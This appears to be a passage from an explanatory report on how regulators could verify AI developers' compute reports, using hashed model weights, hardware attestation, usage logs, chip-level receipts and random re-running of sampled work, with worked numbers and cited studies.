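1. It hashes each piece: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D). These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
2. It hashes the leaves in pairs: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
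3. It hashes the two results together: root = H(ab, cd).

The developer publishes only the root, with a salt if necessary. To prove that C is part of the file, it hands over C and the two hashes d and ab. The regulator calculates c from C, then cd from c and d, and then the root from ab and cd. If the result matches the published root, C is part of the file. The order in which the hashes are combined also shows that C is the third piece.

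A file of 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes) cut into pieces of 4 mebibytes (4,194,304 bytes) has about 238,000 leaves, or 238,419 to be exact. Each level of the tree halves the number, rounding up, to 119,210, then 59,605 and so on. After 18 levels only the root remains. To check one piece, the regulator needs one neighbouring hash per level, and each hash is 32 bytes long:

18 × 32 = 576 bytes

Without a tree, the developer could send a list of all the leaf hashes, which would take up only 7.6 megabytes for one model. The tree saves more space when the developer also hashes thousands of snapshots during training so that an inspector can check samples of the work later. The tree also reveals less, because a regulator with the full lists for two versions of a model could see which pieces had changed.

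Opening a piece exposes everything in it. A 4-mebibyte piece holds about 2.1 million weights at two bytes each, so a developer would presumably allow the check only on a computer that keeps the piece from the regulator. Smaller pieces expose less but require more hashes. In an example from Berghoff with one hash for every 16 weights, the lowest level of hashes takes up half as much storage as the weights. In the terabyte example, where the pieces are larger, that level takes up less than 0.001 per cent as much storage as the weights.

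Berghoff also suggests joining more than two at a time, which leaves fewer hashes to store. If the terabyte file's tree joined 16 at a time, it would have 5 levels instead of 18. But the regulator would need up to 15 neighbouring hashes at each level, so the data for checking one piece would grow from 576 bytes to as much as 2,400.

Cutting the file into pieces also speeds up the hashing. SHA-256 works through a file in order, and each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't help with a single long file. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system for auditing fine-tuning that hashes many pieces at once on AI chips, then joins the results in order and hashes them again.

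*Sentry* (2025), a system for checking models on GPUs, offers several ways to hash a model. The most basic one copies all the layers into one continuous block of memory before hashing them, which requires twice as much memory as the model. Another hashes the layers separately, so the auditor gets a value for each layer as well as one for the whole model. In a confidential report, the layer values would reveal the number of layers.

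A hash tree may also need a separate salt for each piece of the weight file. Whenever the regulator checks one piece, it receives the hash of a neighbouring piece. If that neighbour is guessable, such as a long stretch of zeros, the regulator could confirm a guess by hashing it and comparing the results. The developer can create the salts by hashing a single master secret together with each piece's number, then reveal only the salts for the pieces it opens.

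Even with a sound hash function, two different files can have the same root if the tree is built carelessly. When a level has an odd number of hashes, as the lowest level does here, a program may repeat the last one to complete the pair. A second file that contains the last piece twice then has the same root as the first. Bitcoin's programmers had to add a check against this flaw in 2012.

The tree must also distinguish hashes of pieces from hashes of other hashes. Otherwise someone could take two joined hashes from inside the tree and present them as a piece of the file. Hashing the file's length along with the root and labelling the two kinds of hash differently prevents both problems.

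### What a hashing standard must specify

Changing one weight gives an unrelated hash because SHA-256 reads the file 64 bytes at a time and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value. A one-bit difference changes about half of that value's bits within a single block, and every later step builds on the altered value. The final hashes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, whether the files differ in one weight or have nothing in common. In a Merkle tree, the change affects one leaf and the 18 hashes above it, including the root.

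Two parties that record the same weights in slightly different ways will get different hashes. Berghoff calls for organisations to agree on a list of contents and a tree structure so that they can check each other's records. Gloria Z warns that a loosely specified scheme could also give the same hash to two models with very different properties.

One possible reason for two different models to have the same hash is that the order of the values is left vague, which Gloria Z mentions a designer might do to obscure the architecture. Suppose a standard sorted all the weights by size before hashing, so that the result did not depend on the layout of the layers. A tiny model with the weights 2 and −1 might calculate 2x − y. Another with the same weights in the other order would calculate −x + 2y, and both would have the same hash. A large model's weights can be rearranged in vastly more ways, though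 most of these would produce nonsense. *Sentry* has a similar problem because one of its hashing methods ignores the order of the blocks, so it includes each block's number in the data it hashes.

The hash must also cover the shape of each table of weights. The same twelve numbers could form a table of three rows and four columns or two rows and six, and the two would work differently in a model. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for proving the results of models that score other models' answers, labels each weight value with a hash of the model's identifier, the layer, the role of the table, its shape and the compressed version in use. The labels help stop a provider from attaching a valid proof to the wrong model. But the formula includes no secret random value, so anyone who sees a label and knows the other entries could try likely shapes until one matched. A confidential report could use the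 same labels with such a value, called a salt, added to the hash.

Research on proofs about committed weights sometimes sets these problems aside. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) assumes that the network's architecture is public and that the commitment to the weights is correct. A regulator can't rely on either assumption when the developer is secretive and may be dishonest.

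The number format affects the hash because computers can store the same number in several ways. The number 1 is 3F800000 in a common 32-bit format, 3F80 in one 16-bit format and 3C00 in another. Some machines also store the bytes in reverse order. The standard needs to choose one format for each case and include its name in the hashed data, because the same bytes represent different weights in different formats.

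Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across many, and they may split the same model differently for training and for use. If each chip hashes its own share, moving the model to a different number of chips changes the result. A standard could instead define the pieces by their position in the model, for example as small blocks of rows and columns, and join their hashes in a fixed order. It would also have to specify how to treat identical copies of weights on several chips.

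Compressed copies are harder to identify. Developers often run models with 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which would shrink the terabyte file to 500 or 250 gigabytes and change its hash. Hashing the weights before compression would give all the copies one identity, but Gloria Z gives this as an example of hashing too early. Compression rounds each weight, and a developer free to choose how to round 500 billion weights could produce copies that behave differently but share the original's hash. Hashing every copy in use and recording the compression method would be safer, because an auditor could repeat the compression and compare the result.

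A fine-tuned model also gets a new hash, which the regulator can't use to connect it to the original, so the developer has to declare the link. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and put all the changes in a small additional file. The hash of the main file then stays the same even though the model behaves differently, so the standard should require a hash of both files together.

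*Training Witnesses* (2026) uses a partly geometric commitment to the weights, so an inspector can later link a saved version of the model to an earlier fingerprint by how close they are. This could help a regulator trace a model's history. But a fingerprint that shows how close two models are must reveal something about their weights, so a developer may find it harder to accept than an ordinary hash.

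The standard must also specify when to hash. A hash of a file on disk does not show which weights the chips later load. The startup hash in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* is better evidence of this, but someone could change the weights an hour later. Hashing again at random times would make such a change easier to detect, but would take some computing time. In training, the weights change with every step, so the report should include at least a hash from the start and one from the end.

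Finally, regulators need a way to replace the hash function. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the methods affected, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. These newer methods are meant to withstand quantum computers, and both companies want everyone to adopt them sooner.

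Hash functions are probably not the main concern. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes the American transition as a move to new methods for digital signatures and for agreeing on secret keys, so the signature on a compute report may need replacing before the hash does. AES, a widely used encryption method, has more in common with hash functions than signatures do. An AI model had found an improved attack on a version of AES with 7 rounds of scrambling, but the full version has at least 10, and Aumasson (2026) saw no threat to it in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*. Aumasson was writing in July, before the joint announcement.

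If a hash function weakened, the first problem would probably be collisions, where two different files have the same hash. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A developer who could do this with models might prepare a harmless one for testing and a dangerous one for use. To guard against this, every record should name its hash function. Developers should also rehash registered models with a stronger function while the old one is still secure, because once it weakens nobody could be sure that the new hash belonged to the same file.

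### What a matching hash shows

A regulator can't tell from a hash how large or capable a model is, what data the developer trained it on, or whether it is safe. The regulator can't even be sure that the hashed file is a model, since any file can be hashed.

But when the same hash appears in two reports, the regulator can connect their figures. Suppose the developer in the invented report trains a model in September using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then fine-tunes it in October using another 0.2 × 10²⁵. If the October report gives the September hash as the starting point and a new hash as the result, the regulator can assign a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the new model. If the new hash then appears in a November report on inference, the regulator knows which version the developer says it is running.

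To make such matches possible, the developer has to keep the same salt for as long as it uses the file. If the developer changed the salt every month, the same model would look like a different one in each report. However, keeping the same salt also lets anyone else who obtains the reports link them.

A matching hash does not prove that the declared work used the file. A dishonest developer can copy the hash of a tested model into its report while its chips run a different model. To rule this out, the regulator needs evidence from the hardware or from rerunning some of the work. Even if the file is right, the model may behave differently than it did in the test, because the developer can change its instructions, filters or tools.

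Different hashes are even weaker evidence that two models differ in practice. A developer can change one weight by a tiny amount, or swap two units in a layer along with all their connections, and get a model with a new hash that gives practically the same answers. Either change takes almost no effort, so a developer could use it to disconnect a model from the record of a failed safety test or of the compute that went into it. A regulator could treat any model with an unfamiliar hash as untested until the developer shows where the model came from.

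## Having the hardware sign the report

With attestation, a program the regulator has approved hashes the weights as it loads them and records the work. The chip then signs a statement identifying that program. This makes it harder for a developer to report one model's hash while running another.

The program runs inside a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that no software can read, and stops other programs from changing it. Early TEEs had room only for small, specially written applications. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole "confidential virtual machine", a simulated computer with its own operating system that can run ordinary software. The server's owner can still start the virtual machine or shut it down, but sees only encrypted data.

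### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the regulator wants to check one server in the cluster from the invented report.

1. During manufacture, the chip maker puts a secret key into the processor and signs a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The server starts up in stages: firmware, then a bootloader, then the operating system, then the program that writes the report. Each stage is hashed before it starts, and the chip adds the hash to a register: new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage).
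3. The regulator sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the register's value, the random number and the version of its firmware.
5. The regulator checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the chip maker.
6. The regulator compares the register's value with a list of approved values.

The server's owner can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so its final value depends on every stage and their order. The random number stops the owner from reusing a statement that the chip signed earlier, when the server was still running approved software.

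In practice, chips usually sign with a second key. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Hopper GPUs do this. When the GPU starts up, it derives an attestation key from measurements of its startup hardware and signs the public half with the identity key built into the chip. The regulator checks both keys and asks an Nvidia online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

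The list of approved values needs constant upkeep because every software update produces a new value. Gloria Z argues that when a chip maker fixes a security flaw, auditors should immediately treat any machine still running the old version as insecure.

A developer can use the same check to protect its weights. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps each virtual machine's disk encrypted. A separate service releases the disk's key only if the measurements match the expected values, and only that virtual machine can use the key. Weights stored on such a disk would stay unreadable until the server had proved what it was running.

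### Attaching a usage log

An attestation mostly describes how a machine started, while a compute report covers a whole month. A second pair of keys can connect the two. When the approved program starts, it creates the pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key into the statement that the chip signs. The regulator then knows that anything signed with the secret key came from that program. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a similar method from the company EQTY Lab for recording how a developer trained a model. In that method, a temporary key signs any code or data that the machine loads after startup.

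Gloria Z suggests requiring the approved software to record the compute used in each inference run and regularly add a summary to a log that reveals tampering. For training, a daily entry could contain the hash of the weights, the GPU-hours and the hash of the previous entry. If someone removed or changed an entry, the hash stored in the next entry would no longer match.

If the invented report's 10,000 GPUs sit in servers of eight, there are 1,250 servers, and each signs for 192 GPU-hours a day. Over 30 days this gives:

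1,250 × 192 × 30 = 7,200,000 GPU-hours

Another attested program could check the signatures, add up the hours and sign only the total, so the regulator doesn't have to see all 37,500 entries.

The log needs protection against two simple tricks. An owner could erase the latest entries by restarting a server from an old copy of its disk. Sending each entry to an outside log on the day it is made would preserve a copy. An owner could also slow down the clock that the virtual machine relies on. Random numbers from the regulator help with this, because a statement containing Monday's number can't have been made before Monday.

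Operations are harder to count than hours. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that Nvidia's tools for tracing a GPU's work are disabled in confidential mode, because detailed readings could leak protected data. The program might instead estimate total operations from the number of weights and training tokens, which it can use inside the TEE without revealing them.

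### Joining the processor and the AI chips

In an AI server, a general-purpose processor (CPU) runs the operating system and sends work to the GPUs. The GPUs have their own memory, identity keys and attestations. An attestation from the CPU alone doesn't show whether the GPUs are genuine or protect their data, and one from a GPU alone doesn't show which program is sending it work.

Gloria Z describes a solution from Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services. A small startup program requests an attestation from each GPU, checks it, and adds the result to the statement the CPU signs. The CPU has already measured this startup program, so the regulator can tell whether the program is the approved version.

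The CPU and GPUs also encrypt the data that passes between them. On Blackwell chips, according to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases the encryption keys only after its attestation succeeds. Nvidia notes in its developer documentation that even after attestation, a GPU in confidential mode is not available for work until the user or the management software marks it as ready. The regulator should therefore check that the approved program marks only GPUs that pass attestation.

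### What the signature leaves open

A valid statement establishes that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of code, but not that the code counts correctly. To check that, someone has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program was built from it. The best way to confirm the match is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file. Gloria Z writes that this is not yet normal practice, and that many projects rely on a trusted build service instead.

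A developer may also refuse to show its training code, which can reveal as much as the architecture does. One solution is to split the software in two. A public outer program does the hashing, logging and signing, and it runs the secret code in a sandbox that prevents that code from altering the log. The regulator then has to read only the outer program. However, the outer program may have to rely on the secret code for the number of training tokens, so the FLOP estimate would be less trustworthy than the GPU-hours.

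Settings are another weak point. For example, the approved program may have an option to skip logging for test jobs. If that option is in a file the chip does not measure, the developer can turn it on and the attestation will look the same. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. Software can also change after startup if someone breaks into the operating system.

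The signature also does not rule out other programs running, because the owner could start a second, unlogged virtual machine on the same server.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used TEEs to run safety tests on a model without showing the weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. Their protocol has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer sends it in encrypted form to be compressed. The TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
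2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a new TEE, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result.
3. A third TEE offers the model to users. It refuses to load a model whose hash differs from the audited one, and it signs a statement with each answer that links the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

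The first step would let a regulator link compressed copies to the original. The second could work for compute reports if the TEE signed a usage total instead of a test result.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that has no GPUs. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on an ordinary CPU server and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

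| | TEE | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The TEE was only about 10 per cent slower than an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much per token because it needed a larger server. It cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. (The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU.) The lower accuracy came mainly from compressing the model and giving it less room for text, not from the TEE.

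Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on GPUs with a confidential mode might cut the overhead to about five times. They wrote that such GPUs could not work together in that mode at the time, so a model had to fit on a single GPU. They also acknowledged that users might still extract information about the model through their prompts.

### The cost on newer chips

A year later, Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs working together. They ran the same jobs on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. Answering requests with MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, was about 1.5 per cent slower in confidential mode on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower. When the software was poorly configured, the slowdown was 30 to 40 per cent.

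Calculations inside a GPU ran at nearly full speed. The delays came from encrypting commands to the GPUs and data passing between them, and training involves a lot of this traffic. The overhead measured for training would add three or four days to the 30-day run in the invented report.

But that run would need 1,250 such servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They also left out the time attestation takes and did not test whether the protection works. Their results suggest that the overhead of signed reports is acceptable for inference, but the overhead for a large training run remains uncertain.

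### Receipts that add up the operations

A FLOP threshold applies to a model, and many chips contribute to one set of weights, but a log of GPU-hours shows only how busy a cluster was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware that could track these contributions. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report.

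In one proposed design, a small security chip called a guarantee processor sits between each AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it can monitor all data going in or out of the AI chip. Both chips sit inside a sealed enclosure that erases their secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Several AI chips could also share one guarantee processor.

Whenever an AI chip passes on a result, its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt for the computation that produced it. Suppose three chips contribute 3, 4 and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model. Their receipts can be combined into one for 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which can then be turned into a receipt that shows only that the model used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold.

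Simply adding up receipts would count some work twice, because chips constantly send results back and forth during training. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

To avoid this, each guarantee processor keeps a list with a separate count for every chip that contributed, and sends the list along with the data. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for chips on both lists. In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data chips normally exchange.

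A developer could try to hide earlier work, such as a half-trained model, by bringing it into the cluster disguised as training text. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect outside data and register its hash. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash is at least, say, three months old. With that delay and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by chaining ten runs.

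The method counts only computing that could have influenced the final weights. It would miss abandoned training runs, and failed attempts at generating synthetic data if the chips never passed them on. It therefore suits a threshold for individual models better than a cap on all research computing. The guarantee processor also still needs a way to count the operations on its own chip. Possible methods include reading performance counters, checking the code sent to the chip and measuring the chip's power use, and each has to be hard to fake.

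The design was far from ready for use in April 2025, although a prototype that measured power use existed. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that if chip makers built it into their chips, the new chips would replace the old ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after that work began. Adding it to the network cards that connect AI chips could be faster. They estimated that a major research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million.

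### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already collects usage data from AI chips through a service called Fleet Intelligence. When it announced the service in December 2025, Nvidia described it as optional and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

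On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that, to combat smuggling, it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia says customers can use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, and Nvidia said it would keep checking chips in person at customers' sites.

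The customer installs a program on each server, which sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Customers can view their own data there. The program's source code is public, and Nvidia (2026) says it can also save data to local files. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the program collects, and the list goes well beyond identity and location:

| Subject | Examples of data collected |
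|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number of each GPU, name of the server |
| Network location | Public and private IP addresses |
| Use | How busy each GPU is, how much memory it uses, how active its tensor cores are |
| Energy | Current power use, total energy used |

Tensor cores are the parts of a GPU that do most of the arithmetic in AI work. Their activity could provide the independent utilisation figure that a FLOP estimate needs. If the tensor cores in the invented report's chips were active 40 per cent of the time, this would fit the declared total, but the developer would need to explain a figure of 80 per cent. This is only a rough check, since an active core doesn't always run at full speed.

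The list has no entry for the model, the job or a hash of the weights. Fleet Intelligence can therefore show that chips were busy, but not which model they were working on.

Location is also less certain than identity. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not show where a machine is. An IP address gives some indication. Before the service's release, TechInformed relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had developed software to estimate which country a chip is in, partly from how long it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers.

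Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to check a GPU's firmware and configuration. According to Nvidia, the GPU signs measurements of both, and another Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. These checks run daily or on demand, and only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia does not describe the GPU signing the usage figures. Those come from a program on the customer's own server, so a dishonest owner might be able to change them before they leave the server.

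### Trust in the chip maker

Whoever holds or certifies the chips' keys can sign false reports, so a regulator has to trust a few chip makers and the governments that could pressure them. The regulator could reject reports from chips missing from its own register, but that would not expose a false report signed in the name of a registered chip.

Using another company's checking service does not remove this dependence. Intel's service can verify attestations from Nvidia GPUs on Intel's own system, but it still gets the expected values and certificate status from Nvidia. A Chinese regulator checking an American data centre would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, for both.

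The designs are also largely secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examined the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs by recording and decoding the traffic between driver and chip. Where the software was closed, the paper could offer only what it calls reasoned speculation about how data is protected. It concludes that the lack of public specifications and the complexity of the design make it hard to check the system's security fully.

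Security researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments (TEEs). The risk is greatest when the suspected cheat owns the machine and can work on the hardware undisturbed. Petrie and Aarne think TEE-based records are probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access. Such records may still be good enough for a national regulator, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them.

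Open designs would let each side examine the security chip's design for itself. Gloria Z points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products. The design of a small guarantee processor would also be easier to publish than that of a whole AI chip, which contains far more trade secrets. The factory might not follow the published design, so Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with it.

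Using several manufacturers would reduce dependence on any one of them. Petrie and Aarne propose putting three guarantee processors from different makers beside each AI chip and accepting a result only if at least two of them agree on it. A single dishonest maker could not then falsify a receipt, although it might be able to disrupt the chip's work. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the model easier to steal, because every TEE receives the weights and breaking any one of them can leak the weights. A developer probably wouldn't welcome that trade-off, though a regulator might.

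Physical inspection could deter owners from tampering. Tamper-evident seals and cameras are already used for nuclear materials, and Petrie and Aarne think they could be adapted for AI chips. If an owner has tampered with 100 of 10,000 chips, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. If only 10 chips are altered, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. Inspectors who pick an altered chip must still recognise the tampering, and Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War seals could be defeated.

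Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of their hardware would need occasional inspections. The inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations, although the original idea was that authorities would not have to know where the chips were or what they were doing.

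## Re-running a sample of the work on a computer both sides trust

To find out whether the declared work took place, someone has to repeat it as well as check the data against the hashes in the report. They load the declared weights, feed in the declared input and see whether the declared result comes out. The hashes alone are not enough because a developer could make up 64-character values, and a regulator who never asked for the data behind them would not notice. Even if the developer reveals the data and it matches the hash, this shows only that the data has not changed.

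The developer can load the data onto a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks the hashes, repeats the work and releases only a verdict, so the regulator doesn't have to watch. Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original work, so the regulator picks a small random sample. It must pick the sample after the developer has handed over the hashes, because otherwise the developer could prepare honest records for the sample and make up the rest.

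### Snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out such a scheme for large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It has six steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and hashes the copy. The developer stores the copy. The hash stays on the chip, or the chip signs it and sends it to a server that the regulator trusts.
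2. The developer keeps a "training transcript". This contains the code and settings, the training data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights from regular points in the run.
3. The developer gives the regulator the hashes from the chips, along with hashes of the transcript that explains each one.
4. The regulator picks some chips at random. Inspectors check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
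5. The regulator picks segments of the transcript, and the developer loads the data for them onto a neutral cluster. This is a group of AI chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage.
6. The cluster confirms the hashes, starts from one saved copy of the weights and repeats the training up to the next. It compares the result with the chip's snapshot and reports only "passed" or "failed".

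The cluster can also check whether the run followed the rules, for example by testing the final model's abilities or searching a sample of the training data for code that exploits security flaws.

The snapshots have to come at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. They can be rare. Shavit's example averages one per chip every ten days. At that rate, each chip in the invented report's 30-day run would have a 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95 per cent chance of recording at least one snapshot, and the 10,000 chips together would record about 30,000.

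Inspectors need to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a forbidden run. At full speed, those 314 chips would perform 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. A randomly chosen chip has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being one of the 314 and holding a snapshot, so inspectors would have to check 771 chips over the year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. If the developer owned 10 million chips, inspectors would have to check about 77,000 for the same chance.

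### What Shavit left unsolved

The largest gap is the fake transcript. A developer that has trained a forbidden model might construct a second transcript, with harmless data, that appears to lead to the same snapshot. Shavit started from "proof of learning", an existing method for showing who trained a model, which also repeats only selected segments. Other researchers had already found ways to fool it. The regulator's problem is harder still, because the developer knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more computing on the fake than it spent on the training. Shavit had no method that was both efficient and provably secure, but suggested several partial defences:

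- The rules could require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. A developer then couldn't pass off a half-trained model as a fresh start, or one long run as several short ones.
- The developer could commit to its data and settings before training. It couldn't tailor a fake to a snapshot that didn't exist yet. However, this doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, where some of the training data comes from the model's own attempts.
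- The regulator could keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. The developer would have to commit to a transcript without knowing how the regulator would examine it.

The scheme also had practical gaps. Companies use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The chip's software must also be able to identify which part of the memory holds the weights. Many chips already in use lack the security features the scheme needs.

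### Recording the traffic instead

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working draft, avoids the need for new chips. Its evidence comes from the devices on the data cables, called network taps. For one customer request, the process would go like this:

1. The request enters a group of AI servers, and the answer leaves over the same cable. A tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it and sends the signed hashes to the regulator.
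2. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends. The developer recalculates the hashes to make sure the tap is not leaking anything else.
3. The developer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.
4. Later, the regulator picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link.
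5. The developer loads the data behind those hashes into a sealed "evaluation environment" in its own building, with the details needed to repeat the calculation.
6. The computers there check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation and screen the result for forbidden uses.
7. If the computers agree, both sides receive the verdict. When there is no problem, it might contain nothing but the chosen hashes.

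A developer that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. If the data is there but re-running the calculation gives a different result, the cause could be a lie or a technical fault, and someone has to investigate. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to do this. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every fault as cheating, but routinely excusing faults could let a developer cheat. The draft describes the choice of procedure as partly political and leaves it open.

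The system is still a design. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but nobody has built a tap that meets all the draft's security requirements. Training is harder to record than inference. For inference, the taps can surround a group of a few hundred chips, but a training run may need taps around the whole cluster or on the much faster cables between its chips.

### Choosing the computer

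The verdict is only as good as the computer that produces it. There are at least four candidates:

| Environment | Who vouches for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral cluster (Shavit) | A third party, or both sides together | Both sides must trust the same chips |
| Mutually verified data centre (the Oxford report) | Both sides, after inspecting it | Inspectors may miss flaws hidden inside chips |
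| Three separate computers (Cankaya's draft) | Each party vouches for its own | The regulator's computer handles the developer's secrets |
| Trusted execution environment in the developer's servers | The chip maker | A flaw in the chip, or pressure on its maker, could falsify the verdict |

The neutral cluster is the simplest option if the two sides can find someone to run it. Shavit suggests having one for each type of AI chip, since a different type may not reproduce the developer's results. The Oxford report's data centre doesn't depend on a neutral third party, but if it is outside the developer's premises, the developer has to send the secret data there.

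In a draft, Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore calls for at least three computers with parts from different suppliers: one trusted by the developer, one by the regulator and one by a third party. All the computers receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their results agree.

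A computer both sides trust must be simple enough to secure, but re-running a large model takes fast, complicated hardware. The draft therefore proposes splitting the job between a small, secure device and an ordinary AI server. The device keeps the declared result and sends the server only the inputs. The server calculates the result and sends it back for comparison. Even a tampered server can't simply return the declared result, because the device never shares it.

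The whole environment might fit into three server racks, which would be much easier to guard than a data centre. It would have to be well guarded, since the regulator's own computer would be processing the developer's weights, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A national regulator could probably use something simpler, but the arrangement makes sense between states that would reject any shared chip.

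### How many records to check

If a fraction p of the records is false and the regulator checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1 per cent false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, the same as for the inspectors looking for altered chips. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the regulator needs far more checks:

| Records checked | Chance if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
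|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, the regulator needs to check about 3 ÷ p records chosen at random, where p is the fraction of records that are false. The total number of records makes almost no difference. If one record in 1,000 is false, the regulator needs about 3,000 checks, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

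Even 0.1 per cent of a large company's computing is still a lot. For a developer with a million chips like those in the invented report, it is 1,000 chips, which could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A rule that limits the absolute size of a secret run therefore needs more checks as the developer grows. In Shavit's example, too, a hundred times as many chips require a hundred times as many inspections.

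The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If only half do, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 95 to 78 per cent. With repeated audits at 300 checks a day, the chance of catching a developer with 0.1 per cent false records rises from 26 per cent on the first day to 95 per cent after ten days.

The same calculation applies to honest developers. If one honest record in 1,000 fails because of a technical quirk, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. So sampling on this scale is useful only if honest work almost always passes.

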